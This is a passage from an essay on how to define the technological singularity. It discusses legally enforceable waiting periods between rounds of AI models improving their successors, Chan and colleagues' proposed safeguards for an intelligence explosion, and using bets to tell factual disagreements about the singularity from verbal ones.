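Legislators have a more practical need for a clear definition, because a law has to specify when it applies. A law that told companies to stop before the future became incomprehensible would be unenforceable, since no inspector could tell when that was. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. An inspector could check a waiting period from a company's records.

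A 14-day wait would limit the cycle of one model improving the next to 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. In the old calculation, computer speed passes every limit within four years because each round takes half as long as the last. A minimum length for each round would prevent that result if each round improved speed by only a fixed amount. But later rounds might bring bigger improvements, and some companies might ignore the rule.

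Chan and colleagues argue that many other safeguards must be ready before an intelligence explosion, because they can take years to establish. If a reform takes three years and AI is advancing at ten times today's pace, AI will make 30 years' worth of progress before the reform takes effect. Their suggestions include emergency plans for severe disruption of the labour market, requirements that the government's AI systems obey the law, and access for citizens to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses.

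Someone who accepts the incomprehensibility criterion could support most of these measures, because they would operate before and during the transition. That person would find it harder to justify drafting a constitution now for the copied minds of 2080. Saving for retirement falls in between, because it is also useful if the machines arrive late or never.

### When the dispute is about facts

Asking people to bet can show whether they disagree about more than the word "singularity". Suppose Anna expects superhuman machines but says there will be no singularity, because people will still pay rent to landlords. Ben expects the same machines and the same landlords, but calls the result a singularity. They have nothing to bet on, because they predict the same events. Carla also expects a singularity, but thinks that property will disappear within ten years of the machines' arrival. Although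 she and Ben use the same word, they could bet on whether courts will still enforce leases then.

Someone who dismisses a forecast as "not a real singularity" because it includes wages may only be objecting to the word, or may be predicting that superhuman machines would end wages. That prediction needs evidence about whether customers would still want human workers and what it would cost to replace them.

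Hanson forecast copied minds that pay rent, and the young Yudkowsky forecast the end of human civilisation. They did disagree about facts, including which machines would come first. Hanson was describing copies of human brains that engineers could hardly alter, while Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite itself.
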